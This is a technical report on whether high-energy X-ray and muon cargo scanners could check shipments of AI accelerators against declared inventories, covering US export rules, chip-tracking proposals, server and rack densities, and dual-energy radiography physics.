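# Scanning cargo with X-rays and muons to check shipments of AI accelerators against declared inventories

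## The problem of checking accelerators in transit

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train or run AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) used in data centers. Accelerators travel from factory to data center as freight, and customs services can already look inside freight without opening it, which is called non-intrusive inspection. One common tool is the radiograph, a shadow image formed by X-rays that have passed through an object. Nuclear material behind heavy shielding is harder to find, and physicists have proposed looking for it with higher-energy X-rays and with muons. Muons are particles similar to electrons but heavier, which cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere and which can cross meters of solid material.

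The same machines might show whether a shipment contains the accelerators its owner declared, or reveal undeclared ones. Nobody appears to have published a trial of cargo imaging on AI hardware, so any assessment relies heavily on calculations from known physics and cargo data.

### Why governments want to know where accelerators go

The United States has tightened its export controls on advanced computing in steps since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The controls aim to limit the computing power that companies based in China can use for frontier AI. The rule in force in late 2026 is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. It took effect on November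 19. The bureau cites national security, saying that advanced models could help a rival develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation.

Exporters already needed a license to send advanced accelerators to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The new rule keeps this requirement and extends licensing to shipments bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that goods will be diverted to an unauthorized user or country. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in these five countries if they meet reporting conditions. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for two further groups of countries, D:1 and D:4, according to Morrison Foerster.

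The same server can be legal to ship to an American company's data center in Malaysia but illegal to ship without a license to the company next door. A sensor can test physical claims about a shipment, such as what it contains and how much, but the image doesn't show who will receive it.

Shipments to China itself fall under an earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia H200s and comparable or weaker chips exported from the United States. Among other conditions, an exporter may ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must also test every shipment before export, but it may test a representative sample instead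 of every chip. The test establishes what the goods are shortly before they leave the country, but doesn't cover what happens to them afterwards.

Part of the November rule covers computing power that customers rent over a network, which cargo scanning cannot check. Exporters now need a license when they know that accelerators will go into a data center that sells large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing speed. H200-class chips, as the January rule defines them, have less than 21,000 units each, so the threshold corresponds to more than 570 of them (a calculation from the two rules, not an official figure). The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026),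 describes the license requirement as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment.

International agreements on AI could create a second reason to track the hardware. They remain proposals, but most of the detailed ones depend on knowing where the accelerators are. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a hypothetical treaty in which states report the existence, location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. The treaty would allow data-center chips only in production sites, data centers, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in transit between these for a limited time. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, argue that nations are more likely to accept rules whose violation they can detect early and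 reliably.

Several proposals consider tracking chips more promising than searching for secret data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates following chips from manufacture through their working life as apparently more effective. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain that satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 accelerators of Nvidia's H100 type, but may miss smaller ones. Ownership records also have gaps. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to an owning company. Only a handful of factories make the chips, so counting them at the source is feasible.

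Koopmanschap and Barten would therefore track every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. They concede that acquiring chips outside the agreement, for example during transport, becomes easier when a violation requires fewer chips. They still expect the approach to work at any cluster size, which assumes that someone would notice if chips were removed from a shipment.

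### What a shipment's papers declare

A declared inventory lists the goods that a shipper or a state says are present, with their type, quantity and sometimes serial numbers. For a US export of accelerators, the declaration is spread over many documents. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes which ones an auditor would compare.

The export license, or the paperwork for an exception, shows what the government authorized. A classification number identifies the type of controlled good. The exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment's details electronically before export and receives a transaction number as proof of filing. The commercial invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of intended use should agree with the license on parties, quantities and destination. For transport, an air waybill or a bill of lading describes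 the goods and the parties, and a manifest lists the cargo of a whole container or aircraft. Warehouse records at the destination should confirm that the same quantity arrived.

Serial numbers are recorded less reliably along this chain. License applications and export filings record quantities and end users, but they total shipments over time and do not track what is in a given building. US record-keeping rules do not generally require companies to keep inventory logs, except for one category of approved data centers. An officer scanning a container at a port may therefore have a declared type and quantity to compare with the image, but no list of individual units.

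People can also forge documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness, useful mainly against actors of low to moderate sophistication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would add several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders to the evidence. Wasil and colleagues propose searching customs data for unusual flows, such as a surge of high-performance GPUs into a region well beyond the needs of its declared facilities. Both ideas make it harder to keep a false declaration consistent across many sets of records. But accelerators that enter a country declared as some other product never appear in its GPU statistics, and only examining the goods would correct the record.

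### The blind period between export and installation

Installed accelerators can, in principle, help prove their location. An advanced chip holds a cryptographic key that identifies it, and the time it takes to respond to a trusted server limits how far from that server it can be. This works only once the chip is installed, powered and connected to a network, so a chip boxed on a truck or sitting on a warehouse shelf cannot respond. Avellar and Grunewald state explicitly that the method would not detect a diversion during transit.

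A loss would often come to light only later, when the expected chips failed to arrive. Baker relies on this in proposing that inspectors at a data center or storage site ask to see randomly chosen chips from the reported stock, since a missing chip could reveal a recent diversion on the way there. He also suggests video surveillance throughout transit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the location and owner of randomly selected chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. But by the time anyone notices that chips have not arrived, they may have crossed several borders, and a buyer who is party to the diversion will not report them missing.

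Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods that the United States could put in place within about a year:

- For the location of chips: document checks, on-site inspections, remote video inspections, video walkthroughs that an auditor directs, random requests to return a chip, and location checks based on signal delay.
- For the identity of buyers: stricter customer checks, and audits of those checks.
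- For the use of chips: comparison of the declared use with the customer's line of business, and audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide.

Cargo imaging is not among the ten methods. Document checks are the only one of the ten that covers goods between exporter and data center, and they examine the paperwork rather than the cargo. The omission may reflect the selection criteria rather than a judgment on imaging itself. The selection favored methods that offer good value and can start soon under existing law and with existing technology, and nobody has shown that scanners can recognize an accelerator. Koopmanschap and Barten's classification of the measures in eight treaty proposals includes production tracking, chip registries, financial intelligence and detection of illegal trade, but it also has no category for scanning cargo.

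### Finding, confirming and counting

"Scanning for chips" can mean three different tasks, and a scanner may be good at one of them and useless at another.

Finding undeclared accelerators means searching containers whose manifests list other goods, such as machine parts. The officer has no reference image and no particular reason to suspect one container over thousands of others. The scan must distinguish accelerators from everything else that people ship, including ordinary computers.

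Confirming declared accelerators is much easier, because the officer knows from the papers what should be there and can compare the image with a scan of the genuine product. Few containers are involved, so each can stay in the scanner longer. The danger is that someone has replaced the real goods with something of similar size and weight. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors at a data center. A scan can expose a crude substitute, but it cannot reveal a serial number or prove that a chip works.

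Counting requires less knowledge of the product but a sharper image. To check a declaration of 400 accelerators, an officer must be able to distinguish the individual units, or at least distinguish the servers and know how many accelerators each one holds. Officers can also compare scans from departure and arrival without relying on the paperwork, and if the counts differ, something has changed on the way.

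Baker makes similar distinctions for data centers. His inspectors would find undeclared chips by counting those in server rooms and checking the identifiers of a selection. They would find missing chips by asking to see particular identifiers from the declared stock. These inspectors can open a rack and read a label, however, while a cargo scanner has to work with the doors shut.

### A container as a scanner meets it

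*Scanning of Vehicles for Nuclear Materials* (Katz, 2014) gives the interior of most shipping containers as 2.4 meters wide, 2.4 meters high and either 6 or 12 meters long, with a nominal load limit of 27 metric tons for both lengths. A container's size and load determine how much matter a ray has to cross.

The usual measure is areal density, the mass a ray meets per unit of cross-section, in grams per square centimeter. If the maximum load fills a 12-meter container evenly, a ray crossing from side to side or from top to bottom meets about 94 grams per square centimeter. In the 6-meter container the figure doubles to about 188. (Both are calculations from Katz's dimensions and ignore the container's own walls.)

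Scanner operators often prefer steel equivalent, the thickness of steel that would weaken an X-ray beam as much as the cargo does. Steel equivalent depends on the kind of atom in the cargo as well as on the mass. In Katz's figures, 8 centimeters of plutonium let through 0.29 percent of 5-million-electronvolt X-rays, while 8 centimeters of iron let through 14 percent. These figures imply a steel equivalent of about 24 centimeters for the plutonium, although iron of the same areal density would be only 16 centimeters thick. The excess comes from plutonium's high atomic number (94 protons in the nucleus, against 26 for iron).

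The false positive rate is the share of innocent shipments that a scanner flags. By Katz's count, more than 10 million containers enter the United States each year. If customs scanned all of them, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would cause about 10,000 false alarms a year, and 1 percent would cause about 100,000. Each alarm would lead to a secondary inspection, in which staff take the container aside, open it and unload it.

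### The argument for nuclear cargo, and where chips depart from it

Katz set out to answer whether screening could catch a nuclear weapon or its material in a container. His case for X-rays and muons can be put as five premises:

1. A container offers ample room and weight for shielding.
2. Screening must be fast and raise few false alarms. Cranes move about one container every 75 seconds, and Katz wants a false positive rate preferably below 0.1 percent and certainly below 1 percent.
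3. A nuclear explosive must contain a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, most likely as compact lumps of very dense metal with a high atomic number.
4. High-energy X-rays and muons can pick out such lumps among ordinary cargo.
5. Shielding thick enough to hide the metal is itself a large, compact, dense mass, which the same scan reveals and which innocent cargo seldom contains.

It follows that a smuggler loses either way. Officers see the metal, or they see the shield and open the container.

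A container has room for shielding, which rules out the more obvious approach of detecting radiation from the cargo. Katz simulated neutron detectors on a container's wall during a 12-day voyage. An unshielded plutonium source produced 340 counts. Half a meter of boron-loaded paraffin around the source cut that to 0.08, below the 0.6 counts that cosmic rays produced in a container with no source. The shield did not detectably lower the background count either, so the detectors could find neither the source nor the shield.

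X-rays did better in simulation. A 5-kilogram plutonium sphere stood out in a container that also held 30 tons of iron spheres, which represented engine blocks. A ray could lose more of its strength in the iron than in the plutonium, but the plutonium sphere was recognizable because it was both compact and strongly absorbing. Completely hiding such an object would take about 40 centimeters of solid iron, and Katz considers single masses of that size rare in legitimate trade. Cargo data can test that claim about trade.

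The room for shielding and the pressure for speed are the same for accelerators, but the premise about dense metal may not hold. A bomb maker must use kilograms of a metal that weighs 16 to 20 grams per cubic centimeter. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts the characteristic quantities at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Accelerators have no comparable requirement and consist of silicon, copper, aluminum, plastic and solder, like many other electronics. Baker notes a similar gap in the nuclear analogy, since uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect at a distance and AI has no obvious counterpart.

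Without this premise, the conclusion about shields is also weaker. A heavy shield around accelerators would still look suspicious. But someone smuggling a bomb needs a shield because the metal would otherwise show in a radiograph, and if accelerators look like other electronics, they can be smuggled without one. A scan that raised no alarm would then give inspectors little evidence about whether accelerators were present.

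In other respects chips are the easier case. A nuclear search has to catch a single object on its only journey, while a diversion large enough to matter may involve hundreds of accelerators and repeated shipments. If a scan had only a 20 percent chance of exposing each shipment, and the chances were independent, scanning ten shipments would expose at least one with a probability of 89 percent (again a calculation, with an invented detection rate). Inspectors can also check a declared shipment against its description, which they would not have for a smuggled bomb. How much these advantages help depends on whether accelerators have another signature, in their shape, layout or packing, that scans can detect in place of dense metal.

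## What accelerator hardware looks like as a physical object

Accelerators can be shipped as bare chip packages, as modules or cards with their cooling attached, as servers that hold several of them, or as full racks. Each level of assembly adds metal, which would make up most of what appears in a scan, with the chip itself contributing very little.

### Chip packages and cards

A bare package is a flat square a few centimeters across, with one or more silicon processors and several stacks of memory on a base of resin and copper wiring. Assuming round figures of 6 centimeters square, 4 millimeters thick and an average density of 4 grams per cubic centimeter, a package would weigh just under 60 grams. A ray passing straight through its face would cross about 1.6 grams of material per square centimeter, about the same as in 2 millimeters of steel. Large processors for ordinary servers are built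 similarly.

The package sits on a circuit board with power components and a heat sink, a block of metal fins that gives off heat to moving air. Some of these units plug into a slot like a graphics card. Others, such as NVIDIA's SXM modules, lie flat on a board that holds several of them.

According to Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications*, a small GPU server weighs about 37.8 kilograms with four double-width cards and 42.4 kilograms with eight, so each extra card adds about 1.15 kilograms if nothing else differs. At a common size of 27 by 11 by 4 centimeters, such a card would have an average density close to water's, 1 gram per cubic centimeter. Gaming graphics cards contain the same kinds of parts, and the largest are heavier than this.

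### Servers

NVIDIA lists the DGX B300, a current server with eight accelerators, at 168 kilograms and 44.2 centimeters high, 48.3 wide and 90.4 deep. Its average density is therefore 0.87 grams per cubic centimeter, slightly less than water. Much of the volume is air, because fans have to push a strong current past the heat sinks.

A ray meets about 39 grams per square centimeter from top to bottom, 42 from side to side and 79 from front to back, the same mass as in 5 to 10 centimeters of steel. (These are calculations that treat the server as a uniform block. Real rays would meet more at a heat sink or power supply and less in the gaps.)

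The older DGX A100 also has eight accelerators. NVIDIA lists it at up to 123 kilograms and only 26.4 centimeters high, with almost the same width and depth as the newer machine. Its average density is 1.08 grams per cubic centimeter. The newer machine is heavier but less dense, and its extra height probably makes room for larger heat sinks and more air.

A server's weight is a poor guide to which accelerators it contains. Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* for a larger server list about 90 kilograms with H100 or H200 chips and about 92 kilograms with the newer, faster B200. Export rules treat the H200 and the B200 differently, but the servers' weights differ by about 2 percent. Power supplies affect weight far more. NVIDIA also sells the DGX B300 without its 12 power supplies, for racks that deliver direct current through a metal bar, and this version weighs 45 kilograms less.

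### Racks

The largest unit is a rack that leaves the factory as a single machine. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 design contains 72 accelerators, and several companies build it. Lenovo describes a cabinet 60 centimeters wide, 229 high and 107 deep. It holds 18 compute trays with four accelerators each, and nine switch trays that connect the accelerators to each other. HPE says its version weighs about 3,300 pounds (1,497 kilograms), including coolant.

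Combining HPE's weight with Lenovo's dimensions gives an average density of about 1.0 gram per cubic centimeter. A ray would pass through about 61 grams per square centimeter of material from side to side, 109 from front to back and 234 from top to bottom. HPE gives the height as 249.5 centimeters, which would lower the density to 0.94. Lenovo ships its racks without water, so a rack in transit may be somewhat lighter than HPE's figure.

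Other racks are heavier. HPE lists a variant called NVL4 at 4,161 pounds (1,887 kilograms), which gives an average density of about 1.2 grams per cubic centimeter. NVIDIA's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, weighs about 1.8 metric tons, according to ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), a Russian-language report on the rack's delivery to a Microsoft data center.

A compute tray is much denser than the rack around it. It weighs 29 kilograms but is only 4.4 centimeters high, so its average density is almost 2 grams per cubic centimeter, more than twice that of the DGX B300. Liquid cooling makes this possible because the flat metal cold plates that carry coolant across the processors take up much less room than finned heat sinks. The compute trays make up only about a third of the loaded rack's weight, and the rest is mainly the frame, power equipment, switch trays, cables and cooling.

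The main materials are common industrial metals. Lenovo specifies stainless steel for the pipes that distribute coolant. Copper carries the power and many of the signals. According to Tom's Hardware, the cable assembly at the back of a Vera Rubin rack contains 5,000 copper cables totaling more than two miles in length. Circuit boards add plastic, glass fiber and small amounts of heavier elements such as tin and gold.

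### What packing changes

Crates and foam add a lot of volume but little mass. A packaged DGX B300 weighs 207.6 kilograms and measures 106.5 by 71.1 by 117.8 centimeters. Packing increases the weight by 24 percent and the volume more than fourfold, which lowers the average density from 0.87 to 0.23 grams per cubic centimeter.

The lower average density matters if an officer knows only the weight and outer dimensions. In a radiograph, the server still appears as a dense block inside a much lighter border, because a ray through the middle crosses the whole server plus a little packing.

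Three of these crates fit side by side across the width of a container. A ray along that line would cross all three servers from side to side and pass through about 126 grams of material per square centimeter, as much as in 16 centimeters of steel. By comparison, a maximum load spread evenly through a 12-meter container comes to about 94 grams per square centimeter.

### Comparison with other cargo

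The table compares these figures with those for other goods. Lenovo lists the network switch for the GB300 rack. The sizes and weights of the ordinary server, the gaming cards and the industrial power supply are illustrative assumptions. The plutonium sphere has an assumed density of 16 grams per cubic centimeter, at the low end of the range for weapons materials.

| Object | Mass (kg) | Height × width × depth (cm) | Mean density (g/cm³) | Areal density along each axis (g/cm²) | Steel with the same areal density (cm) |
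|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B300 server | 168 | 44 × 48 × 90 | 0.87 | 39 / 42 / 79 | 5 / 5 / 10 |
| DGX B300 in its packaging | 208 | 107 × 71 × 118 | 0.23 | 25 / 17 / 27 | 3 / 2 / 3 |
| DGX A100 server (older) | 123 | 26 × 48 × 90 | 1.08 | 28 / 52 / 97 | 4 / 7 / 12 |
| GB300 compute tray | 29 | 4.4 × 44 × 77 | 1.98 | 9 / 87 / 152 | 1 / 11 / 19 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack with coolant | 1,497 | 229 × 60 × 107 | 1.0 | 234 / 61 / 109 | 30 / 8 / 14 |
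| Network switch | 11 | 4.4 × 44 × 78 | 0.8 | 3 / 33 / 60 | 0.4 / 4 / 8 |
| Ordinary server (assumed) | 25 | 8.7 × 44 × 75 | 0.87 | 8 / 38 / 65 | 1 / 5 / 8 |
| Crate of 80 boxed gaming cards (assumed) | 160 | 80 × 100 × 120 | 0.17 | 13 / 17 / 20 | 2 / 2 / 3 |
| Industrial power supply (assumed) | 40 | 13 × 43 × 56 | 1.3 | 17 / 55 / 72 | 2 / 7 / 9 |
| Plutonium sphere | 5 | 8.4 across | 16 | 135 through the center | 17 |

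An ordinary server can have the same average density as a DGX B300, and the industrial power supply is denser than both. A packaged DGX B300 is close in density to a crate of gaming cards. No density threshold would separate accelerators from these goods.

The plutonium sphere is at least eight times as dense as anything else in the table, but its areal density through the center is lower than that of a compute tray measured lengthwise. The sphere still stands out, as it did in Katz's simulation, because it is compact and absorbs X-rays strongly. On his figures, it is equivalent to about 25 centimeters of steel, rather than the 17 that its areal density alone would give. The metals in a compute tray are mostly close to iron in atomic number or lighter, so the tray's steel equivalent gets no comparable increase.

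### What is distinctive and what is not

Accelerators also emit no more radiation than other electronics, so passive detectors, which measure neutrons or gamma rays coming from the cargo, could not distinguish them from a shipment of laptops.

The arrangement of the parts is more promising. An ordinary server usually has one or two main processors, while an air-cooled AI server typically has eight large, identical heat sinks in two rows of four. If a scanner can resolve these heat sinks, it can show that the machine is unusual and how many accelerators it probably holds. Other equipment can look similar, though. Cryptocurrency mining machines may contain rows of graphics cards, and industrial power electronics also use large heat sinks.

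A rack has a pattern on a larger scale. Seen from the side, a compute tray averages 87 grams per square centimeter and a switch tray 51, so the two types should appear as bands of different darkness, each a little over 4 centimeters high. A missing compute tray would leave a conspicuous gap, even behind one of the dummy panels that Lenovo requires in unused slots. Counting the trays and multiplying by four gives the number of accelerators, provided that every tray is complete. (The contrast is a calculation from Lenovo's weights and leaves out the frame, cables and neighboring cargo.)

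The pattern identifies a product family more reliably than a specific model. NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide for the earlier GB200 rack lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, the same as in the GB300. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifications give the same numbers for the newest generation. The power equipment differs, with four tall power shelves in GIGABYTE's rack and six or eight thin ones in Lenovo's. An image might therefore distinguish a Vera Rubin rack from a GB300, but telling a GB300 from a GB200 would require finer detail inside the trays.

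Liquid-cooled hardware lacks the grid of tall metal blocks that an officer would look for in air-cooled hardware, because cold plates are flatter than heat sinks and lie within a dense tray. The officer can still look for the regular stack of trays, but only while the trays are in the rack.

### Why the level of assembly matters

Seventy-two accelerators can make up very different shipments. As a GB300 rack they weigh about 1.5 metric tons and stand taller than a person. In nine packaged DGX B300 servers they weigh about 1.9 metric tons and fill 8 cubic meters. But 72 loose cards of the kind in Lenovo's small server would weigh only about 83 kilograms and take up less than a tenth of a cubic meter before packing. (These are calculations, and the cards are less powerful than the accelerators in the other two cases.)

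A rack is easy to find and count because it is large and few other goods in ordinary trade closely resemble it. It is also expensive and delicate. ServerNews describes the Vera Rubin rack as fragile enough to need special transport. A server is smaller, but a scan can still be checked against its internal layout.

Loose cards and modules lack most of these clues. They aren't arranged in a recognizable grid, and each is a circuit board with a piece of cooling metal, like many other electronic products. An officer could still count them in a scan of a declared shipment if the packing keeps them apart in the image. In an undeclared shipment, the officer would have to recognize a few kilograms of electronics among everything else in the container. Bare packages are harder still to recognize because they have no heat sinks.

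### How accelerators travel

Much of this hardware travels by air rather than through seaports. *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025*, a brief from the airlines' trade association IATA, estimates that aircraft carry 56 percent of trade in servers by value, 66 percent of trade in AI-related equipment as a whole and more than 99 percent of trade in memory chips. The server category includes servers not used for AI, so the figure for AI servers could be higher.

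Shippers prefer air largely because of the hardware's high value. AI-related goods made up 53.5 percent of the value of air trade in 2025 but only 7 percent of its weight, so they were worth about 15 times as much per kilogram as other air cargo (calculated from IATA's shares).

GPUs and fully assembled racks go by air, while empty racks and cabling can go by sea, according to the freight company Dimerco in STAT Times' *Is AI boom redrawing the global air freight map?*. Dimerco recently moved 320 server racks, which needed the main decks of several Boeing 747 freighters. It says a fully outfitted rack costs close to $4 million. If all 320 had been GB300 racks, the shipment would have contained about 23,000 accelerators and weighed about 480 metric tons without crates.

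Before final assembly, the parts cross borders separately. Memory chips go from South Korea to Taiwan, where manufacturers build them into servers for export, and other components pass through assembly and testing plants in Southeast Asia. At these stages, a declared shipment may be boxes of chips without the structure that makes a rack recognizable.

Scanners at container ports would therefore miss much of the legal trade, including most complete racks if Dimerco's practice is typical. A program to confirm declared shipments would need equipment at air cargo terminals, where goods arrive on pallets or in aircraft containers. Seaports and land crossings would still matter, because 44 percent of server trade by value does not go by air, and someone who wants to avoid attention could choose a less common route.

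## How high-energy X-ray scanners image a container

A cargo scanner makes images much as a hospital X-ray machine does, but it needs higher-energy X-rays because a container holds far more material than a human body. At higher energies, different materials look more alike.

### From electron beam to image

A linear accelerator speeds up electrons with electric fields and fires them in short pulses at a target made of a metal such as tungsten. The electrons slow down abruptly in the metal and give off some of their energy as X-rays. An X-ray can carry any energy up to that of the electron that produced it. A scanner rated at 6 million electronvolts (MeV) therefore emits X-rays with a broad mix of energies, most of them well below 6 MeV. Researchers often call this a 6 MV beam.

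*Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using deep learning* (Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) describes how these rays form an image. A tall, narrow, fan-shaped beam crosses the container and strikes an equally tall, narrow array of detectors. Each exposure gives one column of pixels. Then either the container moves or the source and detectors do, and software joins the columns into a radiograph. The paper's images came from a 6 MV scanner for railway cargo. Each pixel covers about 6 millimeters horizontally, and the largest images measure 2,570 by 850 pixels.

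*X-Radiography of Cargo Containers* (Katz, Blanpied and colleagues, 2007) proposes a scanner for nuclear searches that uses the same principle but sends X-rays down through the cargo from above. In the simulated version, 10 MeV electrons strike a 7-millimeter tungsten slab 5.2 meters above the container. The resulting X-ray beam descends at 13 degrees from the vertical, and a slot in a thick tungsten plate narrows it to about a centimeter. A tungsten block beneath the container has a narrow hole in front of each detector, aimed back at the source. X-rays scattered by the cargo arrive at the wrong angle and hit the walls of the holes. Without this block, scattered rays would brighten the darkest parts of the image, which matter most in a nuclear search.

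Steel rods, axles and ingots normally lie flat in transit, so a beam from above crosses their short dimension. A horizontal beam might meet them end-on and raise a false alarm. The ground also absorbs X-rays that pass through the container. Katz recommends a maximum energy of about 10 MeV because X-rays above roughly 8 MeV knock neutrons out of atomic nuclei, and neutrons are hard to shield.

The accelerator pulses 100 times a second while the container advances 1 centimeter per pulse, so a 40-foot (12-meter) container takes 12 seconds to scan. A row of 260 detectors gives a resolution of 1 centimeter across the container as well.

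### How much of the beam gets through a server

Lalor and Danagoulian (2023), in *A Semiempirical Transparency Model for Dual Energy Cargo Radiography Applications*, give the basic law of attenuation for rays of a single energy:

I / I₀ = e^(−μλ)

Here I₀ is the intensity of the beam before it meets the cargo, and I is the intensity afterwards. The symbol λ is the areal density, in grams per square centimeter, and e is about 2.718. The mass attenuation coefficient μ, in square centimeters per gram, measures how strongly the material weakens the beam for its mass. It depends on the energy of the rays and the atomic number of the material. Equal layers each remove the same fraction of the beam that reaches them, so if one server lets through a quarter of the beam, two in a row let through a sixteenth.

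The law explains why container scanners need such high energies. Katz and colleagues assume a typical load of 24 metric tons in a 40-foot container, which puts 78 grams per square centimeter in the path of a ray. They give μ as about 0.2 for X-rays below a few hundred thousand electronvolts, so only about one ray in 6 million would get through, compared with 14 percent at several million electronvolts.

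By Katz's figure, 8 centimeters of iron transmits 14 percent of X-rays at 5 MeV. That much iron has an areal density of 63 grams per square centimeter, so μ is about 0.031. The table applies this value for iron, and the low-energy value of 0.2, to the areal densities calculated earlier for NVIDIA's DGX B300 server and GB300 rack.

| Path of the ray | Areal density (g/cm²) | Share transmitted at 5 MeV | Share transmitted at low energy |
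|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B300, top to bottom | 39 | 30% | 1 in 2,400 |
| DGX B300, side to side | 42 | 27% | 1 in 4,400 |
| GB300 rack, side to side | 61 | 15% | 1 in 200,000 |
| DGX B300, front to back | 79 | 8.5% | 1 in 7 million |
| GB300 rack, front to back | 109 | 3.3% | 1 in 3 billion |
| Three packaged DGX B300s in a row | 126 | 2.0% | 1 in 90 billion |
| GB300 rack, top to bottom | 234 | 0.07% | practically none |

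These calculations are for uniform blocks that absorb like iron. In a real server, more of the beam would pass through the gaps and less through the power supplies. A real beam also contains many X-rays below 5 MeV, which the cargo stops more easily. Shikhaliev (2018), in *Computed Tomography imaging of large cargos*, estimates that 40 centimeters of steel weaken a 9 MV beam by a factor of about 130,000. That corresponds to an average coefficient of about 0.037, which would reduce transmission through the row of three servers from 2 percent to 0.9 percent.

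Even 0.9 percent is enough for an image. By Shikhaliev's estimate, a powerful 9 MV source delivers about 3 million X-rays to each pixel when nothing is in the way. About 27,000 would remain behind the three servers, and chance would make that number vary by only 0.6 percent. The greatest thickness that such a scanner can image is about 40 centimeters of steel. Even the GB300 rack seen from top to bottom, at about 30 centimeters, stays below that. (Cargo beyond the limit shows up as a black patch.)

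The screen can lose detail that the detectors recorded. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security*, a 2016 review by Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, reports, citing other work, that most cargo images record 16 bits per pixel, or about 65,000 shades of gray, while ordinary gray-scale displays show 8 bits, or 256 shades. On a plain 8-bit scale, everything behind the three servers would fall within roughly the five darkest shades. A logarithmic scale makes brightness follow the cargo's thickness and restores such detail, although thin objects sometimes disappear.

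### Telling materials apart with two energies

A single radiograph cannot separate a thin piece of steel from a thicker piece of aluminum. A dual-energy scanner therefore measures the cargo with two beams of different maximum energy, such as 6 and 4 MeV. X-rays interact with matter mainly in three ways, and each depends differently on atomic number:

- In photoelectric absorption, an atom takes up the whole ray and ejects an electron. This dominates at low energies and rises very steeply with atomic number (roughly as its fourth or fifth power, divided by the atomic mass).
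- In Compton scattering, the ray bounces off an electron, loses energy and changes direction. This dominates at intermediate energies and is almost the same for every element, gram for gram.
- In pair production, a ray passing close to a nucleus turns into an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. This becomes more common as the energy rises, and it grows with the square of the atomic number, divided by the atomic mass.

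Heavier elements cause more pair production, and the higher-energy beam produces more of it than the lower-energy one, so the ratio between the two readings depends on the material. For each point in the image, the scanner usually uses the two readings to look up areal density and atomic number in a table prepared in advance. The material changes the ratio only slightly, however, because most of the attenuation at these energies comes from Compton scattering.

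Two different materials can sometimes produce exactly the same pair of readings, so the scanner can't tell them apart, even with perfect resolution and no noise. Lalor and Danagoulian (2023) showed this in *Fundamental Limitations of Dual Energy X-ray Scanners* by calculating the readings for many elements and thicknesses and checking the results by simulation. In the weaker beam, a heavy element absorbs more rays photoelectrically, and this can cancel the difference that pair production makes in the stronger beam. A thin piece of a heavy element then looks the same as a thicker piece of a lighter one.

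With beams of 6 and 4 MeV, which some commercial scanners use, iron can't be identified unambiguously below 28 grams per square centimeter, or about 3.6 centimeters of solid metal. That limit falls to 16 grams per square centimeter with beams of 10 and 4 MeV, and to 9 with beams of 10 and 6 MeV. Filtering out the lowest-energy X-rays may reduce the problem considerably. Heavy metals remain ambiguous even in thick pieces, so these scanners can recognize a class of heavy elements but can't distinguish plutonium from the others.

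Bare chip packages, graphics cards and even a GB300 compute tray, if the beam passes through it from top to bottom, fall below the 6 and 4 MeV limit for iron. Complete servers exceed the limit in every direction, but a ray through one crosses aluminum, copper, steel and circuit board, and the scanner can assign only one atomic number to the whole path. Lalor and Danagoulian define this effective atomic number as that of the single element that would give the same two readings. It usually lies between the true atomic numbers of the materials, and it changes with the thickness of the cargo and the design of the scanner.

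If a server's metal were equal parts aluminum, steel and copper by mass, and pair production alone determined the result, the metal would have a calculated effective atomic number of about 23. The plastic and glass in the circuit boards would lower the figure towards 20. Such a value would not be unusual for ordinary machinery. Udod, Van and colleagues describe a common color code in *State of the Art and Development Trends of the Digital Radiography Systems*, in which effective atomic numbers below 10 appear orange, those from 10 to 20 green and those above 20 blue. A server could fall on the boundary between green and blue, and Lalor and Danagoulian point out that results become erratic at the boundaries between such coarse classes.

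Noise adds further uncertainty. Lalor and Danagoulian (2023), in *Atomic number estimation of dual energy cargo radiographs*, simulated boxes of pure materials inside a steel container and added 10 percent noise, which they regard as a worst case. Single pixels were too noisy to interpret, so their method grouped similar pixels before estimating atomic numbers. It estimated 16.2 ± 2.2 for aluminum and 27.3 ± 3.2 for iron. The true values are 13 and 26, and the steel walls account for part of the overestimate for aluminum. A large aluminum heat sink in clear view should therefore be distinguishable from a steel part, but a copper heat sink would not be, because copper's atomic number is 29, close to that of iron.

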